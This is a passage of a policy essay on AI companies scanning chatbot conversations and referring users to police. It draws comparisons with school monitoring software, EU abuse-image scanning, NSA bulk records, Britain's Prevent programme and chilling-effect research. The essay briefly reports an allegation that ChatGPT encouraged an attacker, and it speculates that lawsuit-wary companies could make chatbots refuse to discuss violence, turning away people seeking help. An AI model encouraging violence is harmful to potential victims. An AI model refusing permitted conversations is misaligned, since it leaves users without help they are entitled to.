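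Supporters described the gap of more than three months as a disaster. EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, a statement by the largest group in the European Parliament, put the loss at up to 55,000 reports a day. That figure is hard to believe for Europe alone, because it comes to about 20 million a year, roughly what NCMEC received from the whole world in 2024. German police received about 560 a day that year, and Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, so around 3,000 a day for the EU would be more plausible. That is still a large number, and police statistics for the months of the gap could show how many investigations depended on such reports.

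The EU is now negotiating permanent rules. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) describes the positions recorded in a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for three things:

- known images;
- new images, which are not yet on any list;
- grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online with the intention of sexual abuse.

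Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval. France and Hungary have refused to give up grooming detection.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out altogether. According to a later leak described by Reuter, the Irish presidency of the Council proposed removing the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would permit client-side scanning. The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December without settling the matter, and the final round of talks is due on 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary rules stay in force until 2028.

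Of the three kinds of search, grooming detection most resembles chatbot monitoring, because software has to infer a person's intentions from their words. It is also among the hardest points to agree on. After five years of scanning, the case for it is still unproven. According to a representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil society group, the European Commission's assessment gave no clear answer on whether mass scanning is proportionate.

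### Software that reads pupils' messages

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to search what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Like OpenAI's system, it looks for signs that the writer may hurt someone, but it also covers self-harm, bullying and nudity. Lurye (2025) notes in the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that the companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so outsiders depend on the few districts that count false alarms themselves.

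Gaggle's monitoring software alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The software flagged one pupil for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", and the principal's office summoned members of a photography class after the software wrongly flagged their pictures for nudity. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

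Pupils who write or draw for their courses may be especially likely to set off alerts. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the district, set off at least one between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's arts school, about one in four did, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a reprint of a newspaper investigation. One pupil there had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. Critics of chatbot monitoring have a similar worry about novelists.

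Her case also shows why a false alarm at school can do little harm. The principal could talk to her the same day, and she thought the school was right to be careful, though she found it "a bit much". A counsellor in the district said that alerts gave her a chance to meet pupils she didn't know. An AI company has no counsellor who can see the user in person, and unless the user has linked a parent or trusted contact, its reviewers know of nobody who could talk to the user privately.

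The harm to students is much greater when schools involve the police. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee joked in a school chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's" after friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

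Gaggle's chief executive said he intended the product to find early warning signs before a problem reached the police, and that the school had not used it that way. But a 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The software could not recognise the joke, and adults who could had little discretion under the law. Proposals to make AI companies report threats would also risk sending jokes to the police unless they let reviewers use their judgment.

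Lurye describes another arrest that is even more like a chatbot referral, because a technology company made the report. A teenage girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours. In West Palm Beach, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it, but Lightspeed had already captured the words. Another pupil said someone took the two away about five minutes later. People usually delete a sentence because they have thought better of it, so software that records drafts may report them for thoughts they have already rejected.

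Some alerts lead to hospital instead of jail. The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of them, about one in seven, led to a pupil's involuntary hospitalisation. It is unclear whether this helped the pupils. Some may have been close to suicide, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic.

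Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, so its programme received roughly one alert a year for every 800 pupils, while in Vancouver one pupil in ten had an alert in a single year. The pupils can't differ that much, so probably either the districts use different settings or Polk County counted only the alerts serious enough to reach its officers. A count of flags or referrals from an AI company would be just as hard to interpret without the threshold used to produce it.

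None of these districts has shown that the software made its pupils safer, which would require a comparison with similar schools that don't use it. A third of the alerts in Lawrence concerned something real. That is a far better rate than a chatbot company looking for planned killings could expect from its first flags, mainly because the school software also looks for distress, which is much more common among teenagers.

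### Bulk phone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected the metadata of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but not the content of the calls. The agency wanted to find unknown associates of known suspects. A special court renewed the order for this collection about every ninety days, as the overview in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014) explains.

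Before analysts could look up a number in the records, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable and articulable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism, according to Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*. By the government's count, fewer than 300 numbers met this test in 2012. The agency collected everyone's records but began each search with a number already under suspicion, whereas a chatbot company searches everyone's conversations to find suspects.

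Officials defended the NSA's surveillance by saying it had helped disrupt dozens of plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, had access to classified material when it examined the bulk phone records programme. Its January 2014 report, quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*, found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference" to a counter-terrorism investigation. The board concluded that the programme lacked a viable legal basis and had shown only limited value, and recommended ending it. Two of the five members dissented from that recommendation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

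Collecting everyone's phone records added little because investigators could usually get the same records by asking a phone company about a particular suspect. A chatbot company may hold the only copy of a plan that nobody else suspects, so the finding does not show that chatbot monitoring is useless.

The board's method does carry over to chatbot monitoring. The people who ran the programme believed that it had stopped attacks, and their claims looked convincing until outsiders read the case files and asked what would have happened without the programme. Nobody has done this for chatbot referrals. An auditor could take OpenAI's 200 referrals from one quarter and check, for each, whether the police already knew about the user, and what the police found and did.

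### Facebook's suicide detection

In 2017 Facebook began using software to look for signs of suicide in posts and live videos, without waiting for a friend to report them. Reviewers read what the software flagged, and could send the user information about support or ask emergency services to visit. In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people worldwide in the previous year.

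That is about ten people a day, but the number does not show how many of them were in danger, how many posts reviewers read to find them, or how many users the software missed. The New York Times reported in December 2018 that police in Ohio, after a call from Facebook, had made a woman go to hospital for an assessment even though she told them she was not thinking of harming herself.

Detecting suicide risk, as Facebook did, is easier than detecting planned killings. Suicide is more common than murder, and people who post about it in front of friends may want someone to respond. A visit to someone thought to be suicidal is also meant to help them, so a mistaken one is less likely to lead to a criminal charge. Even so, as of August 2025, OpenAI had chosen not to refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. If that caution is right when a visit could save the user's life,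 it is also a reason to keep a high threshold for reporting suspected violence, which could lead to the user's prosecution.

### Britain's Prevent programme

Prevent, part of the British government's counter-terrorism strategy, relies on people instead of software. Since 2015 the law has required schools, universities, hospitals, councils and prisons to watch for anyone who might be drawn into terrorism. A teacher worried about a pupil can refer him to the police, whose specialist officers decide whether to pass the case to Channel. Channel is a local panel that includes social workers, teachers and health staff. It can offer mentoring or other help, which the person may refuse. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) says that a referral does not create a criminal record.

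Most referrals to Prevent go no further than the police. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), an official review by a senior lawyer, reports 6,922 referrals in 2023–24. Officers judged 87% unsuitable for Channel, and the panels had adopted 512 cases, about 7%, by May 2024. Adoption does not identify a future terrorist. Anderson writes that only a tiny proportion of the people referred will ever engage in terrorism, and that only hindsight can reveal which. Many of the referrals came from teachers who saw the pupils every day, and reviewers who have only a transcript may do no better.

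Children make up a large part of the total. The Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) counted 4,715 referrals of children in 2024–25, and found no clear ideology in 71% of child referrals. At least 65% of the referrals from schools and colleges were sent back to them, and in 93% of those cases Prevent had given the child no support. The Commissioner describes a system in which many adults are worried but nobody takes responsibility. A teacher who refers a child may believe that somebody is dealing with the problem when the only result is a police file on the child.

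Counter-terrorism police keep that file for six years after they close the case, even if it never reached Channel, so a harmless 12-year-old can remain in police records until adulthood. An earlier government review suggested three years for cases that needed no further action, but the Home Office and police decided that the risks of deleting the data sooner outweighed the benefits. The police can also share the file with MI5, the domestic intelligence service, where national security requires it. Anderson notes that taking part in Channel does not appear in employers' background checks, so some fears of permanent damage to a person's prospects are exaggerated.

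Anderson considers it beyond dispute that Prevent has, through Channel, diverted some people from terrorism, and his team verified four such cases from official files or by speaking to the mentors involved. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found evidence of a positive impact on people who receive support. But the auditors said it is inherently difficult to prove that the programme reduces terrorism, and they could not reach their usual conclusion on value for money. Anderson says this is because the attacks Prevent stops are never seen, although its failures are widely known. He adds that a proper test would need a comparison group of similar people who received no help, and many years of follow-up.

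AI companies face the same problem but can offer less help. Channel gives some people a mentor for months, while a referral from OpenAI or Anthropic gives the police a name and some of the conversation.

### The Southport killings

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and injured ten other people. His school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021. Each time the police closed the case without passing it to Channel.

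One reason was that he had no clear ideology, as Garden Court North Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report finds “catastrophic” failures by multiple agencies* explains. He was interested in terrorism and in violence generally, but he did not seem to have the kind of cause that a programme meant to stop terrorists looked for. Anderson believes officers should at least have gathered more information after the first referral, as one assessor had recommended. Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels* reports that a separate review found they had closed the case too soon.

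In June 2019, before the school's first referral, the Home Office and police wrote to the panels asking them to treat an obsessive interest in massacres as a possible sign of danger. The letter described someone much like Rudakubana, but officers still turned him away, so it is not clear that better wording would have changed the outcome. OpenAI's new threshold, which would now cover the Tumbler Ridge attacker, could fail in the same way if reviewers keep judging cases as they did before.

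Police had another chance to stop him after Prevent. In March 2022 they found him on a bus with a knife, and he admitted that he wanted to stab someone. They did not arrest him or search his home, according to the Mersey Reporter. Sir Adrian Fulford, the judge who led the public inquiry, said agencies passed the case to one another in a "merry-go-round". He concluded that the attack "could have been - and should have been - prevented", Arrowsmith (2026) reports in *Southport Inquiry*.

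His finding weakens the usual argument for more detection. The school noticed the danger and reported it three times. The failure came afterwards, as it partly did at Tumbler Ridge, where the police had visited the home and seized guns. If a chatbot company had sent a fourth report about Rudakubana, it would probably have gone to the same police, who could have closed that too. The report might have made a difference if it had contained new information. Fulford's inquiry found that agencies took only a "glancing interest" in what Rudakubana did online, where he had researched terror attacks and school shootings. An AI company can see this part of a person's life, which a teacher usually can't.

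Prevention can also fail after the police pass a case on to Channel. Ali Harbi Ali's school referred him in 2014, and Channel adopted his case. He hid his beliefs from the mentor at their first meeting, and nobody arranged the further meetings that the police had commissioned. In October 2021 he murdered the MP Sir David Amess. Ali killed seven years after his school's referral and Rudakubana more than three years after his last contact with Prevent, so a strict test of imminence would have excluded both when their teachers first became worried.

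The public reaction to Southport put the system under more strain. Counter Terror Business reports that referrals between the attack and the end of March 2025 were 34% higher than in the same period a year earlier, although the Home Office cautioned against attributing the rise directly to the attack. Referrals reached a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025, according to Eastern Eye's *Children aged 11 to 15 lead extreme right-wing referrals, data shows*. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports that Channel adopted 1,810 cases that year, or 18%, up from 11% the year before.

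The higher adoption rate could mean that teachers had become better at choosing whom to refer, or that panels had become afraid to turn anyone away. The National Audit Office found that panels were discussing more borderline cases and that there was a growing risk of different areas deciding them differently, which supports the second explanation at least in part. According to the UK government, its reforms now require a senior officer to approve the closing of a case, which also discourages turning people away. AI companies are under similar pressure after Tumbler Ridge. Each extra referral may be defensible by itself, but together they take up the time of the officers who failed to follow up the serious ones.

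### How the purposes widened

Critics of chatbot monitoring predict that companies or governments will extend it to other kinds of speech. There is considerable support for this prediction in the history of older systems, though companies and governments rarely expanded them in secret and often had decent motives.

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, extending a technique they already used to find child abuse material. In Europe, a legal exception that allows scanning was supposed to last three years but is now due to last nearly seven, and most governments in the negotiations want to make scanning permanent. German police also cite leads from scanning to argue for a rule that would cover every internet user in Germany. The BKA's president told reporters that 75% of leads now identify a suspect,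 and that the share would reach 95% if internet providers had to keep three months of records showing which customer used which IP address.

The phone records programme relied on a very broad reading of a law. Congress had allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation, and the government persuaded a secret court that this could include nearly everyone's call records. Chatbot users have some reason to worry about phrases such as "imminent and credible risk", because a company can interpret them privately without having to persuade a court.

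Prevent widened because it had missed Rudakubana. In 2025, Anderson recommended that the government make clear that the programme covers people who are fascinated by extreme violence but have no ideology. This wider scope might have helped to stop Rudakubana, so it is hard to call it an abuse. But it also brings many more troubled children to the attention of counter-terrorism police, and the Children's Commissioner would rather have local safeguarding teams assess them. The Home Office is also testing ways to spot people at risk online, which would bring a programme that relies on teachers and doctors closer to the automated search that AI companies carry out.

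Some limits have held. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, but only after Snowden exposed it. The European Parliament kept encrypted messages out of the rules it restored in July 2026. For more than three months before that, the scanning had no specific legal basis because legislators had let the exception that allowed it expire. In both cases a legislature had the power to stop the search and knew enough about it to decide, whereas OpenAI's monitoring has no expiry date that legislators could let pass.

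## Experiments and surveys on monitored speech

Snowden's disclosures also helped researchers who study chilling effects, which are hard to measure because nobody can observe a search that a person decided not to make. In June 2013, many people learned at once that the NSA could obtain data from Google, Microsoft and other companies under a programme called PRISM. Researchers could then compare what people read and searched for before and after the disclosures. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an outside event, not the researcher, changes what people know.

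### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose the articles using a list of terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles, which were legal to read, drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

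Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the revelations. That comparison could mislead if traffic was already falling, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. The gap between the lines in June estimates the immediate effect, and the change in slope shows whether it lasted. He found an immediate fall of more than 30%. Some of this came from the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during the wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the fall was just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

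Penney then compared the 30 articles most likely to worry readers with articles on less sensitive subjects. He also recalculated some results to allow for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the next.

| Articles | Immediate fall in June 2013 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sensitive articles related to terrorism | 26%, or 25% after the correction | Rising before, falling after |
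| Domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19%, or 7% after the correction | No significant change |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2% | Falling before and after |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Rising before and after |

Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views that month, so the revelations can explain at most part of the 25% fall. Penney attributes about ten percentage points to them. The domestic security articles are the closest comparison, but the correction widens the difference there from 7 points to 18, so the result depends heavily on it. Also, a statistically significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in another don't establish that the two falls differ.

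The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. The Signpost's review, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), pointed out that Penney's study counted only desktop visits to articles, at a time when readers were moving to their phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole cover all platforms, so they could keep rising while desktop traffic to almost any article fell. The infrastructure articles are a better guide to the later trend, and they lost readers throughout.

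News could also explain some of the immediate drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew extra readers to articles about terrorism, and their interest may have been fading by June. Penney removed the effect of the Gaza wars, but a rise in traffic just before the revelations would make the later fall look larger. He acknowledges that he could not tell which countries the readers were in or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

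He also asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That was higher than their ratings of how sensitive the subjects were, but below the midpoint of 3. If the answers are a fair guide, most of the effect came from a minority of readers, and the rest kept reading as before.

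### Google searches for sensitive terms

Penney adapted his method from a study of Google searches by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), they tracked 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its largest trading partners throughout 2013. The terms came from the same government list, from Google's own list of popular searches, and from volunteers who suggested embarrassing subjects. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government, a friend or others.

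Searches for terms that raters thought could get someone in trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the revelations, compared with searches for other terms. The fall was larger in the United States than elsewhere. Searches for terms that might get someone in trouble with a friend also fell abroad, but not in the United States. This difference is some evidence that Americans were reacting to government surveillance in particular, rather than becoming more private about everything.

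Marthews and Tucker tested other explanations. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis for 2012, using a date in early June when nothing relevant had happened. The drop in the United States remained when they looked only at the five weeks before and after the revelations, so a slow change in people's interests is a less likely cause. Controlling for the amount of news coverage made almost no difference.

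The size of the effect is less certain. Penney quotes a fall of 5% for the same study, and an earlier draft had found the change only in the United States. The data come from Google Trends, which measures the relative popularity of searches, not their number, so they can't show how many searches disappeared. When people online cited the 2014 draft to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this a wild exaggeration. Searches of interest to the government had decreased slightly while total searches kept growing.

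### How long people stay worried

In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Sören Preibusch tracked American web users from May 2013 to January 2014. He measured searches on Microsoft's Bing, visits to pages about privacy, and use of tools that conceal a person's identity online. Interest in privacy rose after Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance, then fell back to its earlier level or below, although newspapers kept covering the story. Visits to Wikipedia's article on privacy were 23% higher at first but returned to normal by the second week. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, rose by up to 10%, and only between the third and fifth weeks.

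These results are more compatible with the other two studies than they seem. Preibusch measured whether people learned about privacy or took steps to protect it, whereas Penney and the Google study measured whether they avoided particular subjects. Avoiding a subject is much easier than installing Tor. Someone can decide not to look up dirty bombs without first reading about surveillance, and Preibusch's data would not show that decision. His results do give reason to doubt that a single piece of news will keep the public worried for long.

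People's own accounts suggest larger changes. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22% of American adults said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the revelations. Among those who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 17% said they had changed their use of search engines this much. In a 2013 survey by PEN, the American writers' organisation, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves. Writers may be more sensitive to surveillance than most people, and those who had censored themselves may have been more likely to respond. People can also report what they think they should have done, which is one reason Preibusch gives for preferring records of what they did.

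Together, the studies make it likely that some people avoided lawful subjects after learning about government surveillance. The best estimates of the immediate fall are around 5% to 10%, and none of the studies establishes that the fall lasted for years.

### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

Justice Clark predicted that the Tarasoff duty would increase violence, partly because avoiding a therapist might put someone in danger. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested the prediction by comparing homicide rates under different state laws. He estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised the homicide rate by 5%.

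An earlier version of the analysis is a chapter of Edwards's dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011). States adopted their laws in different years, and some required therapists to warn while others only permitted it. Edwards compared each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed, using death-certificate data from 1981 to 2003. He used states whose laws had not changed at that point to estimate what would have happened without the change. His model allowed for permanent differences between states, national changes from year to year, and a separate trend in each state. It also controlled for unemployment, policing, other crime and many other factors.

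The estimated increase was about four homicides a year for every million people, or roughly 26 a year in a state of six million. Edwards suggested several ways in which the laws could cause this:

- patients who know about the duty hide violent thoughts from their therapists;
- some patients avoid treatment altogether;
- therapists refuse patients who seem risky, because treating them could lead to a lawsuit;
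- therapists avoid asking about violence, so that they never learn anything they would have to report.

In each case a dangerous person goes without treatment that might have prevented a killing. The study doesn't show which of these happened, because its data contain only homicide totals, with no record of whether a particular killer had seen a therapist, avoided one or never thought of seeing one.

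### How far to trust the homicide estimate

To check whether the laws had merely coincided with a general rise in crime, Edwards looked at other offences and found almost no relationship between the laws and manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery. Homicides also did not rise before the laws took effect, as they might have if legislators had been reacting to a wave of killings. When he left out killings by strangers, the estimated effect grew by about seven percentage points. That fits the theory, since a duty to warn usually concerns a victim whom the patient can identify.

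The size of the effect is harder to believe, because the laws apply only when a patient reveals a serious threat. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were the same, a 5% rise in all homicides would require killings by this group to increase by half. He argues that the relevant group is larger, because it includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment. But even if this larger group committed 20% of homicides, its killings would have to rise by a quarter.

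More than half of the states Edwards lists as having a mandatory duty adopted it between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was spreading through American cities and driving up murder rates. Crack reached different places at different times, so national averages can't fully account for its effect. Edwards had data on federal cocaine arrests only from 1993 onwards, so for the earlier years, when most of the laws changed, he controlled for the drug with an index based on drug-related deaths.

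Economists have also since found that this kind of statistical model can give a distorted estimate when a law's effect grows over the years, because the model partly uses places that adopted the law early as a comparison for those that adopted it later. Edwards estimated a larger effect after the first two years, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Researchers disagree about which states had a duty to warn. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, note that Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty in a 2012 review, whereas a 2002 survey by other researchers counted 27. Edwards included states such as Alabama and Georgia, where courts had only indicated that they would impose the duty if a suitable case arose. Random classification mistakes would usually make an effect look smaller, so they can't easily explain his result, but mistakes correlated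 with differences in crime could bias it in either direction.

Therapists' beliefs about the law also matter. Edwards cites a survey in which 86% of psychologists knew about the duty, but Johnson and colleagues report that early research found widespread misunderstanding of what each state required. If therapists in states without a duty thought they had one, they would have changed their behaviour too, and comparing the states would miss part of the effect.

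Clark's prediction therefore has some support, but one study with these weaknesses is not enough to conclude that duty-to-warn laws cause hundreds of deaths a year. The study does undermine the Tarasoff majority's assumption that the main harm of the duty would be unnecessary warnings. Lawmakers who require reports to save lives should at least consider that the requirement might also cause deaths.

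### What therapists saw in their patients

Surveys of therapists offer more direct evidence of patients holding back. Edwards describes one from 1978, in which a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In another from 1993, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. He warns that therapists may have exaggerated this reluctance because they wanted to get rid of a law that exposed them to lawsuits. They could also describe only the patients who still came to see them.

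Someone who wants to hurt another person has at least as much to fear from speaking as patients who hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians, because he could also be prosecuted. He may also want help less than they do, in which case the reporting rule would have little to do with his silence.

How a therapist gives a warning seems to matter as much as whether the therapist gives one. According to Johnson and colleagues, therapists who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand reported that it had helped the relationship or made no difference. Warnings they had not discussed damaged it. An AI company can't safely discuss a warning with the user first when it believes an attack is close, because doing so could lead him to act sooner or help him avoid the police. The advance and later notice that Cheon and colleagues propose would be the nearest equivalent.

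### Applying these results to chatbots

The Snowden studies concern government surveillance, and the homicide study concerns therapy. Chatbot monitoring differs from both in ways that could make its chilling effect larger or smaller.

Chatbot users could be more cautious than the Wikipedia readers in Penney's study. Those readers had little reason to think that reading an article about terrorism would bring the police to their homes, whereas chatbot users can now read about people the police arrested for what they typed. A conversation also reveals much more about someone than a page view does. But OpenAI says that it refers conversations to the police only when they involve a serious risk to others, while the NSA's interests were secret and seemed almost unlimited. A user who believes OpenAI might still ask freely about drugs, debts or an affair.

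Even a small effect could involve many people. If monitoring silenced 10% of the two million users in the earlier example who typed thoughts of killing someone, that would be 200,000 mostly harmless people, about a thousand times the number of referrals in a quarter. Each would probably lose far less than someone the police arrest by mistake, but counting only mistaken referrals could miss most of the people monitoring affects.

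The homicide study applies less directly to chatbots, because its explanation depends on therapy preventing violence, and the average chatbot conversation may not do as much good as the average hour with a therapist. If a chatbot calms an angry man or persuades him to see a doctor, monitoring that scares him away could be dangerous. If it encourages him, as ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the Tumbler Ridge attacker, scaring him away might protect people.

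Edwards's point about therapists avoiding risky patients may apply better to chatbots. A company that fears lawsuits can make its chatbot end the chat or refuse to discuss violence. This could turn away people who would have been willing to talk, like the new mother with frightening thoughts.

The homicide result concerns laws that required therapists to warn. For laws that only permitted a warning, Edwards found no significant effect, though his estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. United States federal law currently at most permits AI companies to report an emergency, so his findings give more reason to worry about making referral compulsory than about the present system.

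In a 2025 study cited by Cheon and colleagues, Tran and colleagues found that chatbot users regard their conversations as sensitive. Whether users accept disclosure to a third party depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A referral to the police cannot leave out identifying details, because the police need to know who the user is, and users can hardly give informed consent while companies keep their referral criteria secret. Still, people who object to having their conversations shared for ordinary purposes may accept a referral when a user is plotting a murder.

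### How to measure the effect directly

AI companies could produce much better evidence from their own records. OpenAI disclosed its referrals to the police on 26 August 2025, which provides a clear date for comparison, as the Snowden revelations did. Researchers could count conversations about violent thoughts before and after that date, and see whether they fell more than conversations about cooking or software. Mental health topics that OpenAI doesn't refer to the police, such as suicide, would be an especially useful comparison. If people also wrote less about suicide, they either misunderstood the policy or didn't trust it. The company could publish totals without revealing anybody's messages.

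Such a study would still have Penney's problem, since other news and new versions of the chatbot might change what people talk about. A controlled experiment would avoid this. Researchers could recruit volunteers and randomly tell some of them that company staff may report dangerous conversations to the police, and others that nobody will read what they write, provided this is true. Any difference in what the two groups were willing to discuss would come from the notice. The experiment could also test whether examples of what the company does and doesn't report make harmless people less afraid.

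A fall in violent conversations would need careful interpretation in either design, because the people who stopped could include novelists asking about murder methods, distressed people looking for help, and attackers who had become more careful. The chilling effect that critics describe covers only the first two groups. Attackers who stop may lose the chatbot's help, which is a benefit, but the company also loses its chance to notice them.

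### Asking people what they would accept

Opinion polls measure whether people approve of surveillance, not whether it changes their behaviour. In July 2013, according to a Pew poll that the Google study cites, 50% of Americans approved of the government's phone and internet surveillance and 44% disapproved. By January 2014, 53% disapproved. So about half the public supported the surveillance while searches for sensitive terms were falling. Somebody can think a programme is justified and still avoid a subject that might attract its attention. A poll on referral, whichever way the majority went, would therefore not prove whether people still felt free to speak.

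The wording of a poll on referral could change its result without anyone having changed their mind. Consider two possible questions:

- Should an AI company tell the police if a user describes a plan to kill someone?
- Should an AI company search everyone's private conversations for possible threats, and report some users to the police?

Both questions describe the system that OpenAI operates. The first mentions the dangerous user but not how the company found him, so it would probably get more support. A poll that included only one of the questions would also fail to identify people who accept a duty to act but not a duty to search.

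A fair survey question would also have to mention mistakes. Respondents who assume that every reported user is a killer may answer differently once they learn that most could be harmless, as in the earlier example where 22% of referrals were correct. Pollsters could give randomly chosen groups different error rates and see at what rate support drops. They would then learn roughly how many mistaken police visits people would tolerate to prevent one attack. The referral formula depends on this value judgment, which studies of attackers cannot provide.

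## How courts weigh security against privacy

If a government requires monitoring, judges may have to decide how many mistaken police visits are too many. People often call this balancing security against privacy, but lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether balancing is a sensible way to decide.

### The idea of a balance

The American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *Terror in the Balance*, argue that governments should have wide latitude to adjust liberties in an emergency, and that judges should not second-guess security policy. They describe a frontier of policies where any gain in safety or liberty reduces the other. When a threat grows, they argue, safety becomes more valuable, and a sensible government gives up some liberty to get more of it. The book's general claim is that governments choose the right point on this frontier better than courts do during emergencies.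 It does not defend any particular security measure, as a Christianity Today review, also titled *Terror in the Balance*, points out.

The argument for judicial deference has some force for chatbots, since a judge knows less than the police about who is planning attacks and less than OpenAI about what its software can detect. But the argument is strongest when a court has no time to learn more. A law on scanning conversations would probably last for years, long enough for a court to ask for error rates and outcomes.

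In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that talk of a balance hides who loses liberty and who gains safety. He separates trade-offs within one person's life from trade-offs between people. A driver who has to wear a seat belt gives up a little freedom for his own safety. But when a passenger sees Muslim men praying before a flight and complains until the airline removes them, the men lose liberty for whatever safety she may gain. Waldron thinks rights exist to limit what a majority can take from a few people for its own benefit, so a government can't treat rights as one more item to trade.

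Chatbot monitoring involves both kinds of trade-off. Everyone loses some privacy when conversations are scanned, and everyone might be safer as a result, but a harmless user whom the police question is harmed far more than the rest. These users are likely to come disproportionately from certain groups, such as people with psychiatric illnesses and people who write violent fiction. Most voters could support monitoring, correctly believing that most of the harm will fall on other people.

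Security measures may endanger the few people whose liberty they restrict. Waldron gives the example of Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent electrician whom London police shot dead in 2005 because they mistook him for a terrorist suspect. A mistaken referral of an AI user to the police carries a small risk of a similar shooting if armed officers go to the user's home.

In an earlier essay, *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), Waldron also argued that a loss of liberty does not prove a gain in safety. People may welcome a harsh measure because it shows that the government is doing something. Macdonald (2009), in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, adds that a measure can increase security by X in one respect and reduce it by Y in another. Talk of a balance leaves it unclear whether to count the gain as X or X − Y. For chatbots, X would be the harm that referrals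 prevent. Y would include any violence by people who stopped seeking help and any attack the police missed while visiting harmless users.

According to Macdonald, the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval, rose from about 8,500 requests in 2000 to 56,000 in 2004. He asks whether a stricter threshold for these requests might have made the country safer by focusing the FBI's work.

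Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, answers that such objections do not refute the theory. If a policy is below the frontier, a government can improve both security and liberty, and it has to trade one for the other only after it has made those improvements. This is logically sound, but it makes the theory less useful for defending a particular law, because the government must first show that it cannot improve both. Chatbot monitoring is probably below the frontier. Police could follow up more carefully on the reports they already receive, and companies could tell users about mistaken referrals once any danger had passed. Neither change would require searching more conversations.

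The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whose abstract appears in Schneier (2007), *Data Mining and the Security-Liberty Debate*, complains that courts defer to the government's claims about how well a security measure works, then weigh one individual's right against the safety of the whole society, which makes the right look small. Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* observes that the metaphor of balance keeps returning after people reject it, most vividly in debates about surveillance. European and Canadian judges still balance security against privacy, but their tests require them to ask several other questions first.

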